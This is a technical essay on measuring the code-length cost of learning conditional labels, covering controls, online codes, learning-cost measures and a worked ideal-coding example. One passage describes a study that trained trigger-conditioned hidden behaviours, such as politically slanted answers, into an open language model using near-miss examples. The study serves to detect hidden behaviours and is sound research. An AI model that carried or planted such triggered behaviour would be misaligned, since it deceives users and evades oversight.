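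Another control applies the condition to every review of a randomly chosen set of films. The learner can then memorise the films, as Hewitt and Liang's probes memorise words. For 200 films, each with a 10% chance of selection, recording which ones carry the condition takes about 94 bits on average. The actual code length will be higher, since the learner has to identify each film from its reviews and cannot predict the label of a film's first review. Subtracting the code length under the real condition from the code length under this control gives the number of bits the learner saves by recognising sequels as a class. The control requires several reviews per film, because with one review each it is the same as shuffling individual reviews.

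Shuffling the existing values of c preserves the condition rate exactly, whereas new random draws preserve it only on average. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) shuffles only the training labels and tests the probe on the real ones. That does not work for a prequential code because it has no separate test set. One should therefore shuffle the condition once, before computing any labels.

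A partial shuffle can rule out a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states from a model's reasoning lead to a correct answer when patched into the model. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only from the position. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, so position remains as informative as before. Probes trained on the real labels beat those trained on the shuffled labels in all 50 cases. If sequels mostly belong to certain genres, shuffling the condition within each genre would show whether the learner detects more than the genre.

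A single random condition may be unusually easy or hard by chance, so repeating the draw helps. *Refit the Probe* (2026) uses ten permutations across three model seeds and gives the control probes the same capacity and training budget as the real ones. On one task with a baseline of 0.5, its mean control accuracies all fell between 0.498 and 0.502. Code lengths may vary more, particularly when a random condition applies to only a few groups of inputs.

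*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects to the assumption that a representation contains no information about random labels, after its own probing method predicted random part-of-speech tags with 74% accuracy. The objection seems right insofar as a representation that identifies the word already supplies the input to the lookup table that assigns the tags. But the control is still useful for code lengths if we take it to measure the bits needed to learn a lookup table, rather than the bits needed to encode labels unrelated to the representation.

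*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) uses control functions, which randomise the representation instead of the labels. Zhu and Rudzicz show that the two approaches have errors of almost the same form, and they regard the two approaches' choices of probe as highly consistent. However, in their experiments with three languages, the rank correlations between the two criteria were only 0.09 to 0.16. For a code-length gap, randomising the condition is better, because scrambling the representation would also destroy the information the learner needs for g.

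### Irrelevant conditions and near-misses

A random condition has no simple description, so comparing against one doesn't show whether the condition of interest adds more code length than other natural conditions. To test this, one can replace "the film is a sequel" with an irrelevant condition, such as "the review is in the past tense", that holds equally often and changes the same number of labels, while keeping g and h the same. If both versions take 200 bits more to encode than the unconditional labels, the difference reflects switching between g and h in general and has little to do with sequels.

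Near-misses are inputs that resemble the condition but do not meet it, such as reviews of remakes and spin-offs. Without them, a learner can use a broader cue ("the film belongs to a franchise") that gives the same labels on all the data. The code length then reflects whichever cue is easiest to learn, which may not be the condition the designer intended.

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) included near-misses when they trained conditional behaviours into Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model. Their training sets had between about 3,000 and 10,000 examples. Ninety percent were ordinary instructions, about 5% met the condition, and about 5% were near-misses with ordinary, helpful answers. One model gives politically slanted answers only if the user both claims to work for the federal government and asks for a policy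 position. A set of 10,000 examples would contain about 500 near-misses. If half of them mentioned a government job without asking about policy, a learner that relied on the job alone would wrongly treat about 250 inputs as meeting the condition.

Two of their other behaviours would need changes before they could serve as labels. One model answers with one of 30 Voldemort quotes when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter, but not when the user merely mentions the books. If the quote is chosen uniformly at random, encoding it takes 4.9 bits per answer however well the learner knows the condition, so a single fixed label would be better. Another model responds to racist prompts with a probability that rises with how racist they are. A binary condition would need a threshold on how racist the prompt is, and the response would have to be deterministic on each side of it. Otherwise the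 code length would include the randomness of the response.

One can measure what the near-misses add by building a second data set with ordinary inputs in their place and comparing the gap on the two data sets. Comparing only the conditional code lengths would not be enough, because g itself may be harder to apply to near-misses.

The table lists the label sets and the subtractions they permit. Every subtraction uses one learner, and all but the last use the same inputs in the same order.

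| Label sets to build | Subtraction | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional labels; g on every input | Conditional − unconditional | The code-length gap |
| h on every input; g on every input | Second rule − g | How much harder h is to learn than g from the same number of examples |
| c as the label; g as the label, both balanced | Condition − g | How much harder the condition is to detect than g is to learn |
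| Conditional labels with c shuffled across inputs; conditional labels | Shuffled − real | Bits saved because the learner can find the condition |
| Conditional labels with c random for each group of inputs; conditional labels | Random groups − real | Bits saved by recognising the condition as a class instead of memorising groups |
| Conditional labels; the same with an irrelevant condition at an equal rate | Real − irrelevant | Extra cost of this condition compared with another natural one |
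| Conditional and unconditional labels, on inputs with and without near-misses | Gap with − gap without | Cost of learning exactly where the condition stops |

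## Computing the online code length and isolating the cost of learning

The code lengths of all these label sets come from the same calculation. Retraining after every label takes too much compute, so researchers usually send the labels in blocks and retrain only between blocks.

### The block-wise procedure

1. Fix everything that Alice and Bob have to share: the learner, its random seeds, the order of the inputs, and the block boundaries t₁ < t₂ < … < t_S = n.
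2. Encode the first t₁ labels with the uniform code, which takes t₁ log₂ K bits for K classes.
3. Train a new probe, starting from the agreed initial weights, on all the labels sent so far.
4. Before training on any label in the next block, compute the probe's cross-entropy on that block and add it to the total.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the last block.

Voita and Titov write the result as

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ p_θᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their inputs), for i = 1 to S − 1,

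where θᵢ stands for the probe's weights after training on the first tᵢ labels. If the software reports a block's mean loss in nats, multiply it by the number of labels in the block and divide by ln 2 to get the block's contribution in bits.

Voita and Titov end the first block at 0.1% of the data. The next five boundaries each double the previous one, up to 3.2%, and the last five are at 6.25, 12.5, 25, 50 and 100%. This keeps the blocks short at the start, where the loss usually changes fastest. The schedule needs ten training runs, and their training sets add up to almost exactly the size of the full data set. If each run makes the same number of passes, the whole calculation therefore takes about as much computing as training one more probe on all the data. The last block contains half the labels, and the probe that encodes it has trained on the other half.

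Voita and Titov's standard probe halves its learning rate whenever a pass through the data fails to lower the minimum loss on a separate development set, and training ends after four such passes in a row. Bob can follow this rule only if he also has the development labels. Their part-of-speech data has about 40,000 of these, while the first block has only 950 labels. For a small label set, it is cleaner to fix the number of training steps in advance, or to set aside some of the labels already sent and use them to decide when to stop.

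Other papers train differently in step 3. Yang and colleagues use 40 blocks of geometrically growing size and continue training from the previous block's weights. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* updates a single model batch by batch and encodes each batch just before training on it. Because these are different learners, their code lengths are not comparable with those of a probe retrained from scratch for every block.

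### A small case with two label sets

Suppose there are 1,600 film reviews. The unconditional labels record whether a review is positive. The conditional labels are the same, except that they are flipped for reviews of sequels, which make up 10% of the data. The boundaries are at 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 labels, and the losses are hypothetical.

| Labels in the block | Labels the probe has trained on | Unconditional, bits per label | Unconditional, bits | Conditional, bits per label | Conditional, bits |
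|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | None (uniform code) | 1.00 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 0.60 | 60 | 0.90 | 90 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 0.40 | 80 | 0.75 | 150 |
| 401–800 | 400 | 0.25 | 100 | 0.55 | 220 |
| 801–1,600 | 800 | 0.20 | 160 | 0.35 | 280 |
| Total | | | 500 | | 840 |

The code-length gap is 340 bits. The first block adds nothing, because the uniform code takes one bit per label whatever the labels are. The last block adds 120 bits, as much as the block before it, even though the difference per label halves from 0.30 to 0.15 bits.

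### Real and random part-of-speech tags

Voita and Titov used this procedure to compare real and random part-of-speech tags on 950,028 words from the Penn Treebank, a collection of annotated English text, with 45 possible tags. Their probe had two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. On the layer just above ELMo's lowest, its accuracy was 97.5% on the real tags and 91.9% on the random ones. The code length was 96 kilobits for the real tags (about 0.10 bits per label) and 515 kilobits for the random ones (about 0.54 bits per label). Accuracy was only 5.6 points lower on the random tags, but their code was more than five times as long.

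Code length was also more consistent than accuracy between random seeds. The probe was more accurate on this layer than on the top layer with one seed (97.48% against 97.31%) but less accurate with another (97.38% against 97.48%). The code lengths of the two layers stayed well apart for all five seeds that Voita and Titov tried.

In another experiment, they replaced all of ELMo's weights above the lowest layer with random ones. On a larger part-of-speech data set, probes on the layer just above the lowest were 97.8% accurate with the trained weights and 95.7% accurate with the random ones. The code took 192 kilobits with the trained weights and 294 with the random ones, so code length again separated the two much more clearly than accuracy did.

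### Prequential and variational codes

The online code is not the only way to include the model in a code length. In a variational code, Alice sends the weights explicitly but only as precisely as necessary. She and Bob agree on a prior distribution α over the weights, and she trains a distribution β over weights instead of a single set of them. The code length is

L(variational) = KL(β ‖ α) + the average cross-entropy of the labels under weights drawn from β.

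KL(β ‖ α) is the number of bits Alice uses to encode the weights. A weight that can vary widely without making the predictions worse adds few bits, because Alice doesn't have to specify it precisely.

Blier and Ollivier found prequential codes much shorter than variational ones. The MNIST labels took 4.10 kilobits with the prequential code and 22.2 with the variational code (24.1 elsewhere in the paper). The CIFAR10 labels took 45.3 and 89.0 kilobits, respectively. This surprised them, since variational training explicitly minimises the variational code length, and they call the reason for the gap an open problem.

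The variational code length equals the length of the exact Bayesian code plus a divergence between β and the true posterior distribution. The variational code may therefore be longer than the prequential one because the optimizer failed to find the best β, because the family of distributions it searched, in which every weight is an independent Gaussian, contained no good approximation, or because the exact Bayesian code is itself longer. Blier and Ollivier doubt that the prior was the cause, because several priors gave similar results. They also chose the best network separately for each code, so the figures don't compare two codes for the same network. Small networks gave the shortest variational codes, and the one for CIFAR10 had a test accuracy of only 66.5%, compared with 93.3% for the network used for the prequential code.

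Under strong assumptions, classical theory predicts that two-part, Bayesian and prequential codes all take about n H(Y | X) + (d/2) log₂ n bits, where n is the number of labels, d is the number of parameters and H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty about a label given its input. For a million parameters and the 50,000 labels of CIFAR10, the second term alone would be 7.8 million bits, or 47 times the length of the uniform code. The assumptions clearly fail for networks of this kind.

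Voita and Titov found no such advantage for the prequential code. On the layer discussed above, the variational code took 85 kilobits for the real tags and 470 for the random ones, slightly less than the online code in both cases. They suspect that Blier and Ollivier's poor variational results came from the particular variational method used. Voita and Titov's method removes unneeded units during training, leaving 55 and 35 units in the probe's two hidden layers for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the random tags. These counts are informative about the probe, but the method requires a special probe and loss function. The online code works with an ordinary probe, so it is usually more practical.

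With the online code, a large network may overfit the first few blocks and do worse than the uniform code on the next ones. In one of Blier and Ollivier's runs on CIFAR10, the loss per label fell below that of the uniform code after 1,000 examples, but the total stayed above the uniform total until 5,000. They shortened the codes by switching between several models as the data accumulated, even when the models were the same network stopped at different points in training.

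### Labels that stay unpredictable

Some labels remain hard to predict however many examples the probe is trained on. The people who labelled the reviews may have made mistakes, or the representation may lack the necessary information. If a random 5% of binary labels are wrong, even a perfect model needs 0.286 bits per label on average. This comes to 458 bits for 1,600 labels and 4,582 for 16,000, and none of it is due to learning. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) point out in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* that if any such uncertainty remains, the total code length grows without limit as the data set grows.

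This part cancels in the code-length gap if the two label sets are equally unpredictable in the long run, but often they are not. For example, some reviews do not reveal whether the film is a sequel, so the probe cannot determine whether to flip their labels, however long it trains. The conditional labels then take more bits per label than the other set, and the gap keeps growing after the probe has learned all it can.

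The learning cost is the code length minus what a reference model would need to encode the same number of labels, so its value depends on the reference.

**Prequential regret** uses the final model's loss on the training labels:

regret = L − n × (training loss of the final model).

Yang and colleagues use this name for it. Blier and Ollivier had interpreted the same difference as the information that the trained weights contain about the data, and Voita and Titov as the cost of the probe. (Whether it really is the description length of a model is a question for a later section.)

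**Excess description length** uses the final model's loss on new examples from the same source:

excess = L − n × (test loss of the final model).

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* introduced it to study whether fine-tuning brings out an ability that a language model already has or teaches it a new one. The definition assumes a model that trains on one example or batch at a time, but the same subtraction is possible with block-wise retraining.

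**Surplus description length** uses either the lowest loss that any model could achieve or a tolerance ε that the researcher chooses. In the version with a tolerance, Whitney and colleagues define it as

surplus(ε) = Σᵢ max(0, ℓᵢ − ε),

where ℓᵢ is the expected loss on new examples of a probe trained on i labels. The sum has no upper limit, but its terms become zero once the probe reaches the tolerance, if more data never makes the probe worse.

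### The subtractions on one set of numbers

In the film review example, suppose we train a final probe on all 1,600 labels of each set. The table gives the reference losses in bits per label and the resulting learning costs in bits. The best achievable loss is higher for the conditional labels because some reviews do not reveal whether the film is a sequel.

| Quantity | Reference loss, unconditional | Reference loss, conditional | Unconditional | Conditional | Gap |
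|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total code length | – | – | 500 | 840 | 340 |
| Regret (training loss) | 0.10 | 0.12 | 340 | 648 | 308 |
| Excess (test loss) | 0.18 | 0.28 | 212 | 392 | 180 |
| Surplus (best achievable loss), first 1,600 labels | 0.15 | 0.20 | 260 | 520 | 260 |
| Surplus (tolerance) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 140 | at least 440 | at least 300 |

For the unconditional labels, regret is 500 − 1,600 × 0.10 = 340 bits. The surplus above the tolerance is summed over blocks. The first block contributes 100 × (1.00 − 0.25) = 75 bits, and the next two contribute 35 and 30. The probe reaches the tolerance after 400 labels, so later blocks add nothing. The conditional probe has a test loss of 0.28 after all 1,600 labels, which is still above the tolerance, so 440 bits is only a lower bound on its surplus.

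In this example, the surplus over the best achievable loss is the closest measure of the cost of learning. Its gap is 80 bits smaller than the gap in total code length, because the conditional labels take 0.05 bits more per label even at the best achievable loss, and 1,600 × 0.05 = 80. However, the best achievable loss is seldom known outside made-up examples.

Excess is easier to compute because it only needs a test set, but it treats anything the probe has not yet learned as unpredictable. The conditional probe's loss is still 0.08 bits per label above its best achievable loss, while the unconditional probe's loss is only 0.03 above its own. The excess gap is therefore another 80 bits smaller than the surplus gap, although those bits reflect a condition that the probe has not finished learning.

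Regret has the opposite problem, because it rises when the probe memorises its training data. It equals the excess plus n times the difference between test loss and training loss. This second term adds 128 bits to the unconditional cost and 256 to the conditional cost, so 128 bits of the regret gap come from heavier overfitting. In the extreme case, a probe memorises 1,600 random binary labels and brings its training loss to zero, so all of the roughly 1,600 bits in the total count as regret. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* shows that the expected excess is zero here, because the probe has learned nothing about new labels. This assumes that the test loss stays at the level of random guessing, but a probe that has memorised its data may be overconfident about new examples, which would raise the test loss and could make the excess negative.

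Negative excess or regret is a useful warning. Excess can be negative if training continues long after the test loss has started to rise. Regret can be negative if the final model fits the training labels worse than the earlier models predicted them. Yang and colleagues found negative regret in three of 99 networks trained on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes. All three were small, had very strong weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and classified fewer than a quarter of their training images correctly.

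Yang and colleagues also trained 540 networks on CIFAR10 and found a correlation of 0.92 between regret and the difference between test and training loss. This is partly expected, since both quantities subtract the training loss and a network that fits its training data unusually closely will tend to score high on both. The correlation is some evidence that regret detects overfitting, but that is a reason for caution when using regret to measure the cost of a condition, where the aim is to measure how hard the condition was to learn and not how much the probe memorised afterwards.

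### Choosing a tolerance

Using a tolerance avoids the need to know the best achievable loss, but if the tolerance is below that loss, no probe ever reaches it and the surplus is infinite. Whitney and colleagues suggest training a large model on the raw data and using its validation loss as the tolerance. For practical purposes, one can instead choose the performance that the application needs.

For a conditional function, the tolerance has to be lower than the loss of the best predictor that ignores the condition. Otherwise, a probe may reach the tolerance without learning the condition, and the surplus will leave out the cost of learning it. Suppose a condition flips 1% of otherwise fully predictable labels. A probe that knows the unconditional rule but ignores the condition can reach a loss of 0.081 bits per label by giving the unconditional answer a probability of 99%, so it would pass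 a tolerance of 0.1 bits. If the condition flips 10% of the labels, the best such probe has a loss of 0.469 bits per label.

Using the same tolerance for both label sets makes sense if the question is how many extra bits it takes to learn the conditional function equally well. If one set is inherently less predictable, a reasonable alternative is to set each tolerance slightly above that set's best achievable loss, so that the resulting gap excludes the permanent difference in predictability. The report should state both tolerances.

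### How the answer depends on sample size

The representation with the shortest total code length can change as the data set grows. Whitney and colleagues illustrate this with a parity problem. Each input is a string of d random bits, and the label is 1 if an odd number of the bits at certain secret positions are 1. One representation is the original string, and the other is a single bit that equals the label except for random errors.

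Suppose d is 100 and the single bit is wrong 10% of the time. A probe that predicts the label from this bit with 90% confidence needs 0.469 bits per label from the start and never improves. With the original string, each labelled example gives one linear equation for the secret positions. A learner that solves these equations can predict a new label with certainty if the new string is a combination of earlier ones. Otherwise it has to guess, which takes one bit, and this can happen at most 100 times. After 50 labels, the code for the noisy bit takes about 23 bits and the code for the string takes about 50. After 1,000 labels, they take 469 and 100. The totals cross at about 213 labels.

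Once there is enough data, a surplus does not change with the size of the data set, but the ranking may depend on the tolerance. At a tolerance of 0.5 bits, the surplus is zero for the noisy bit and about 50 bits for the string. At 0.1 bits, it is infinite for the noisy bit and about 90 bits for the string. The noisy bit is better for quick, rough predictions and the string for accurate ones.

Whitney and colleagues saw the same kind of reversal in real data. On MNIST, they compared raw pixels with two learned representations, one from a small image classifier trained on CIFAR10 and the other from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and reconstruct them. With 60 labels, the autoencoder had the shortest code at 94 nats, followed by the classifier at 123 and the pixels at 147. With 31,936 labels, the classifier had by far the shortest code at 2,165 nats, compared with 4,898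 for the autoencoder and 5,002 for the pixels. By then, a probe on the pixels had a lower validation loss than one on the autoencoder (0.10 against 0.13 nats), but the autoencoder's total code was still shorter because its probe had predicted the early labels better.

At a tolerance of 0.1 nats, the classifier's surplus was 261 nats and the pixels' surplus was 1,837. The autoencoder did not reach the tolerance, so its surplus of 1,705 nats was a lower bound and did not show that it was better than the pixels. With 60 labels, no representation reached the tolerance, so Whitney and colleagues' method gave only lower bounds. Ranking the representations by total code length would not have shown that the data were insufficient.

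The ranking of ELMo's layers also changed with sample size. On the part-of-speech task, with Voita and Titov's probe, the lowest layer had the shortest code on a sample of 461, and the next layer had the shortest on a sample of 474,838.

The code-length gap between two label sets can change sign as the number of labels grows. Suppose a condition holds for a quarter of the reviews and sets their labels to 1. The sentiment labels are noisy and take 0.4 bits each even after training. Once the probe has learned the condition, the labels of that quarter take almost no bits, which saves 0.1 bits per label on average. If learning the condition takes 150 extra bits, the gap after n labels is about 150 − 0.1n, which is +50 bits at 1,000 labels and −150 at 3,000. Someone who had only the total at 3,000 labels might conclude that learning the condition takes no extra bits.

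### Low learning cost without learning

A low regret or excess may also mean that the probe has learned nothing. *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues, 2020) used the online code to compare versions of the language model RoBERTa trained on one million to about 30 billion words, as well as three untrained models with random weights. For each of ten linguistic tasks, the paper divided the total code length into a part for the data, which is the final probe's training loss, and a part for the probe, which is the regret.

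The total code length fell as the amount of pretraining text grew, mostly within the first 100 million words. Regret, however, was generally smallest for the models with random weights. Zhang and colleagues explain that a probe can extract hardly any of the linguistic features from random representations, even with the full training set. Its final loss is about as high as its first, so its regret is small. On many tasks, regret rose with some pretraining and then began to fall with much more, perhaps because the features had become easier to extract, but the pattern was too inconsistent for Zhang and colleagues to draw a conclusion.

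This does not contradict Voita and Titov's finding that the probe's part of the code length was much larger for random tags than for real ones. A probe can memorise random tags, but its training loss falls only after many examples, so the regret is high. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the training loss stayed high.

Regret can also be low for conditional labels that the probe fails to learn. Suppose half the films are sequels, the labels of their reviews are flipped, and a linear probe cannot represent the resulting function. The probe needs about one bit for every label, from the first to the last, so 1,600 labels take about 1,600 bits, and both the regret and the excess are close to zero. If the unconditional labels have a regret of 340 bits, the gap in regret is about −340 bits, and the conditional function seems much easier to learn. The surplus avoids this problem. With a tolerance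 of 0.25 bits per label, it is at least 1,200 bits and would keep growing with more data. Reports of a learning cost should therefore always include the final test loss, and preferably compare it with the loss of a predictor that uses only the class frequencies.

### Reporting the whole curve

Reporting the loss on every block is better than choosing a single summary. Whitney and colleagues plot the loss on new examples against the number of training labels and show that the usual measures can all be read from this curve. The validation loss at a given sample size is one point on the curve. The total code length is the area under it up to n labels, and the surplus is the area between the curve and the tolerance. Their ε sample complexity is the number of labels at which the curve reaches the tolerance. In the film review example, this is 400 labels for the unconditional function and more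 than 1,600 for the conditional one.

A reader can calculate any of these quantities, including the surplus for a different tolerance, from the block losses, the block boundaries, and the final training and test losses. The curve requires no additional training beyond the final probe. To reduce noise, Whitney and colleagues averaged each point over several resampled data sets and initializations (eight for MNIST, four for ELMo). Their software trains many probes in parallel. It builds a set of curves for small tasks in about two minutes on one graphics processor, and it took about an hour for the part-of-speech task.

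The shape of the curve can also show what the probe learned and when. Suppose the condition holds for 10% of inputs and flips their labels, and the labels are otherwise predictable. A curve that levels off near 0.47 bits and later falls suggests that the probe learned the unconditional rule first and the condition afterwards, while one that stays at 0.47 to the end suggests that it never found the condition. This is easier to check if the loss is plotted separately for inputs where the condition holds and for the rest, since a probe that ignores the condition will do badly on the flipped labels and well on the others.

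## A worked example: the price of a condition under an ideal code

The film review losses in the previous section were hypothetical. With a simple enough learner, we can calculate the code-length gap exactly and see how many bits a condition has to add when the learner wastes almost none.

Suppose there are 1,024 film reviews. The representation of each review has one coordinate for g(x), its sentiment, and 1,000 coordinates that each record a yes-or-no property, such as whether the film is a sequel. Each property holds for 64 reviews, or 1/16 of the total. The unconditional labels equal g(x), and the conditional labels are the same except that they are flipped for the 64 reviews of sequels. The learner is given the position of the g(x) coordinate, so it only has to predict whether each label equals g(x).

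### The Krichevsky-Trofimov estimator

The learner makes this prediction with the Krichevsky-Trofimov (KT) estimator, which dates from 1981. It counts agreements and disagreements and adds half to each count. After a agreements and b disagreements, the probability that the next label agrees is

(a + 1/2) / (a + b + 1).

The unconditional labels always agree with g(x), so they receive probabilities of 1/2, 3/4, 5/6, 7/8 and so on. The first label takes 1 bit, the second 0.415 and the last about 0.0007. The product of the first n probabilities is the binomial coefficient C(2n, n) divided by 4ⁿ, which is very close to 1/√(πn). The code length is therefore

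L(n) ≈ ½ log₂(πn) = ½ log₂ n + 0.83.

For 1,024 labels, this comes to 5.83 bits. The counting model from the background section, which adds one instead of a half, would take 10.00 bits. This roughly matches the theory in *Applications of Universal Source Coding to Statistical Analysis of Time Series* (2008), where the KT estimator's error is half that of the add-one rule.

The KT estimator also works for less regular labels. *Context Tree Switching* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2011) restates the bound that, for every binary sequence of n labels, the KT code takes at most ½ log₂ n + 1 bits more than the best fixed probability chosen in hindsight. For 1,024 labels, the bound is 6 bits. Like the counting model, the KT estimator averages exactly over all fixed probabilities, but it puts the most weight on those near 0 and 1.

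### Four code lengths

If the learner is given the relevant property, "sequel", it can keep one KT counter for sequels and another for all other films. Each counter then predicts a constant sequence. The 960 agreements take 5.78 bits and the 64 disagreements take 3.83, for a total of 9.61. The two counters would also encode the unconditional labels in 9.61 bits, because a KT counter uses the same number of bits whether its labels always agree or always disagree. The extra 3.8 bits come from fitting a second counter, whether or not the labels flip.

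If the learner has to find the property, it can keep a pair of counters for each of the 1,000 candidates and average their predictions, starting with equal weights and shifting weight towards the pairs that predict well. The mixture's probability for the whole label sequence is the unweighted average of the 1,000 pairs' probabilities, so it is at least a thousandth of the "sequel" pair's probability. The search therefore adds at most log₂ 1,000 = 9.97 bits, for a total of at most 19.57 bits.

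If the learner ignores the condition, a single counter has to predict 960 agreements and 64 disagreements. *Achieving the Empirical Capacity Using Feedback Part I* (2008) notes that, for any sequence, the KT code length per label is close to the entropy of the observed frequencies. Here the entropy is 0.337 bits per label, or 345.4 bits for all 1,024 labels, and fitting the counter adds another 5.3 bits.

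| Labels | Learner | Code length in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | One counter | 5.8 |
| Conditional | Two counters, condition known | 9.6 |
| Conditional | Two counters for each of 1,000 candidates | at most 19.6 |
| Conditional | One counter, condition ignored | 350.7 |

The rows use different learners, but the code-length gap must be measured with the same learner on both label sets. We can build such a learner by adding the single counter to the mixture, giving it half of the initial weight and dividing the other half among the 1,000 candidates. This adds at most 1 bit to either code length. The unconditional labels then take 6.7 bits and the conditional ones 20.6, so the gap is about 14 bits. If the learner could not use the condition, it would need about 345 more bits for the conditional labels than for the unconditional ones.

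### When using the condition begins to pay

With few labels, ignoring the condition gives the shorter code, because the saving is still smaller than the number of bits needed to find the property. Suppose k of the first n labels disagree with g(x). Dividing the KT probabilities shows that two counters with the right condition save exactly log₂ C(n, k) bits compared with one counter. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k positions out of n, so the saving equals the number of bits needed to specify which labels are flipped. For 64 flips in 1,024 labels, the saving is 341.1 bits.

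Since the search adds at most log₂ 1,000 bits, using the condition pays as soon as C(n, k) exceeds 1,000, if not earlier. With two flips this happens at 46 labels, and with three flips it takes only 20. If every sixteenth label is a flip, the conditional code is still 1 bit longer after 32 labels but 4 bits shorter after 48. Setting k to n/16 and allowing fractions gives a smooth approximation,

saving ≈ 0.337n − ½ log₂ n − 9.2,

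which reaches zero at about 35 labels. Beyond that point, each further label saves about a third of a bit.

With a million candidate properties instead of a thousand, the search adds 19.9 bits, and the break-even point moves only from about 35 labels to about 66.

### Bits per parameter and bits to locate the condition

In general, a condition adds roughly ½ log₂ n bits for each extra parameter the learner has to fit, plus the bits needed to identify the condition among the alternatives.

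The first term reflects how precisely data can determine a parameter. From n labels, one can estimate a frequency to within about 1/√n, so only about √n values are distinguishable, and specifying one of them takes ½ log₂ n bits. For d parameters, this gives the (d/2) log₂ n term of the previous section's formula. Reznik (2026) reports in *Optimal Weighting of Training Data in Adaptive Coding* that the KT estimator achieves this term up to a constant. Krichevsky proved that for any predictor there is some source on which its total excess is at least this large, again up to a constant. Codes that plug in a single best estimate can depart from the formula, as Grünwald and de Rooij (2018) found in *Asymptotic Log-loss of Prequential Maximum Likelihood Codes*.

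The n in this formula is the number of examples used to fit the parameter, which may be far fewer than the whole sample. *Context-tree weighting and Bayesian Context Trees* (2022) derives this result for models that keep separate counts for each context. In our example, the counter for sequels takes ½ log₂ 64 + 0.83 = 3.83 bits, because only 64 reviews affect it.

The second term depends on how the learner weights the candidates. A candidate with initial weight w takes at most −log₂ w bits to locate, so a learner that gives "sequel" a weight of 1/8 needs at most 3 bits. Context Tree Weighting, a compression algorithm that Veness and colleagues describe, gives more weight to simple conditions. It predicts each bit of a file from the bits just before it, averaging over all the trees that divide this recent history into contexts. There are 26 such trees for histories of up to three bits. Equal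 weights would assign each tree 4.7 bits, whereas the algorithm's weights assign 1 bit to the tree that ignores history and 7 bits to the one that distinguishes all eight three-bit histories.

The same calculation works for more complicated conditional functions. If the condition is that two of the 1,000 properties both hold, there are 499,500 possible pairs, and identifying the right one takes 18.9 bits. If the condition switches to a second rule h instead of flipping g, and the representation exposes 1,000 candidates for h, finding h adds another 10 bits. The conditional labels then take about 30 bits, including the bits needed to find the condition. An ideal learner therefore needs tens of bits for a conditional function built from features that the representation already exposes. The formula can't be applied to a neural probe by counting its weights, because its assumptions fail for large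 networks, as the previous section showed for CIFAR10.

### How one label can rule out many hypotheses

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* uses a toy model of "hypothesis collapse" to show how a single yes-or-no label can pick out one of many candidates. A learner begins with m equally likely hypotheses and receives one example whose label only one of them predicts. Its uncertainty about which hypothesis is right falls from log₂ m bits to zero, but the code length grows only by the label's surprise, which is the number of bits needed to encode that label.

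The paper illustrates this with the question "What is 2 + 2?". Depending on the task, the right response might be "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". A single example shows which kind of response the task calls for. If the three are equally likely at first, encoding that example's label takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. The paper suggests that something similar happens when fine-tuning on a few examples brings out an ability that a language model already has.

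One example can add more than log₂ K bits when there are K possible labels, although the formal result gives this as the maximum (1 bit for binary labels). The main case assumes that exactly one hypothesis predicts the observed label and that each label is predicted by m/K of the m hypotheses, which can both be true only if m equals K, as in the arithmetic question. If only one of 1,000 equally likely hypotheses predicts a binary label and that label occurs, its probability was 1/1,000, so encoding it takes 9.97 bits. Because such labels are rare, the learner's expected surprise is still at most log₂ K bits. In this example, it is only 0.011 bits.

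If every hypothesis predicts its labels with certainty, a label's surprise exactly measures how much it narrows the set of hypotheses. A label that eliminates half of the weight takes 1 bit to encode, and one that eliminates three quarters takes 2. Narrowing 1,000 equally weighted hypotheses to one therefore takes 9.97 bits in total, regardless of the number of labels.

Suppose the properties of the film reviews are independent of each other. A flipped label rules out about 15/16 of the remaining candidate conditions and takes 4 bits to encode. An ordinary label rules out about 1/16 of them and takes 0.09 bits. After two flipped labels and 30 ordinary ones, fewer than one wrong candidate remains on average, so an ideal learner can find the condition once it has seen about two reviews of sequels.

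### A learner that needs forty examples

Now replace the ideal learner with one that can represent the switch but needs 40 reviews of sequels to learn it. Until then, it gives each flipped label a probability of 1/32, so each takes 5 bits. After that, it predicts the flips almost perfectly. The code-length gap is about 40 × 5 = 200 bits. (If the learner also leaves a 1/32 chance of a flip on the roughly 600 other reviews it meets in the meantime, that adds another 27 bits.)

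The labels and the representation are the same as before, and the ideal gap is still 14 bits. The other 186 bits of the measured 200-bit gap, or 93%, come from the learner's inefficiency. Someone who attributed all 200 bits to fitting one more parameter and locating the condition would infer that there were about 2¹⁹⁶ candidate conditions, when there were only 1,000.

Researchers often interpret the code length above the final loss as the description length of the trained model, as Marty and colleagues do. Yang and colleagues prove only that the expected regret is an upper bound on the description length of the network's parameters, provided the network fits its training labels almost perfectly. An upper bound can be much too high. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* similarly notes that prequential coding is not necessarily the best compression a given learning algorithm allows.

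A low learning rate can lengthen the code without changing the final model. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* compares two runs of gradient descent on the same linear regression problem, one with a tenth of the other's learning rate. With enough training, both reach the same optimum, but the slower run has a longer code because its predictions improve more slowly at first. The extra bits therefore cannot be part of the final model's description.

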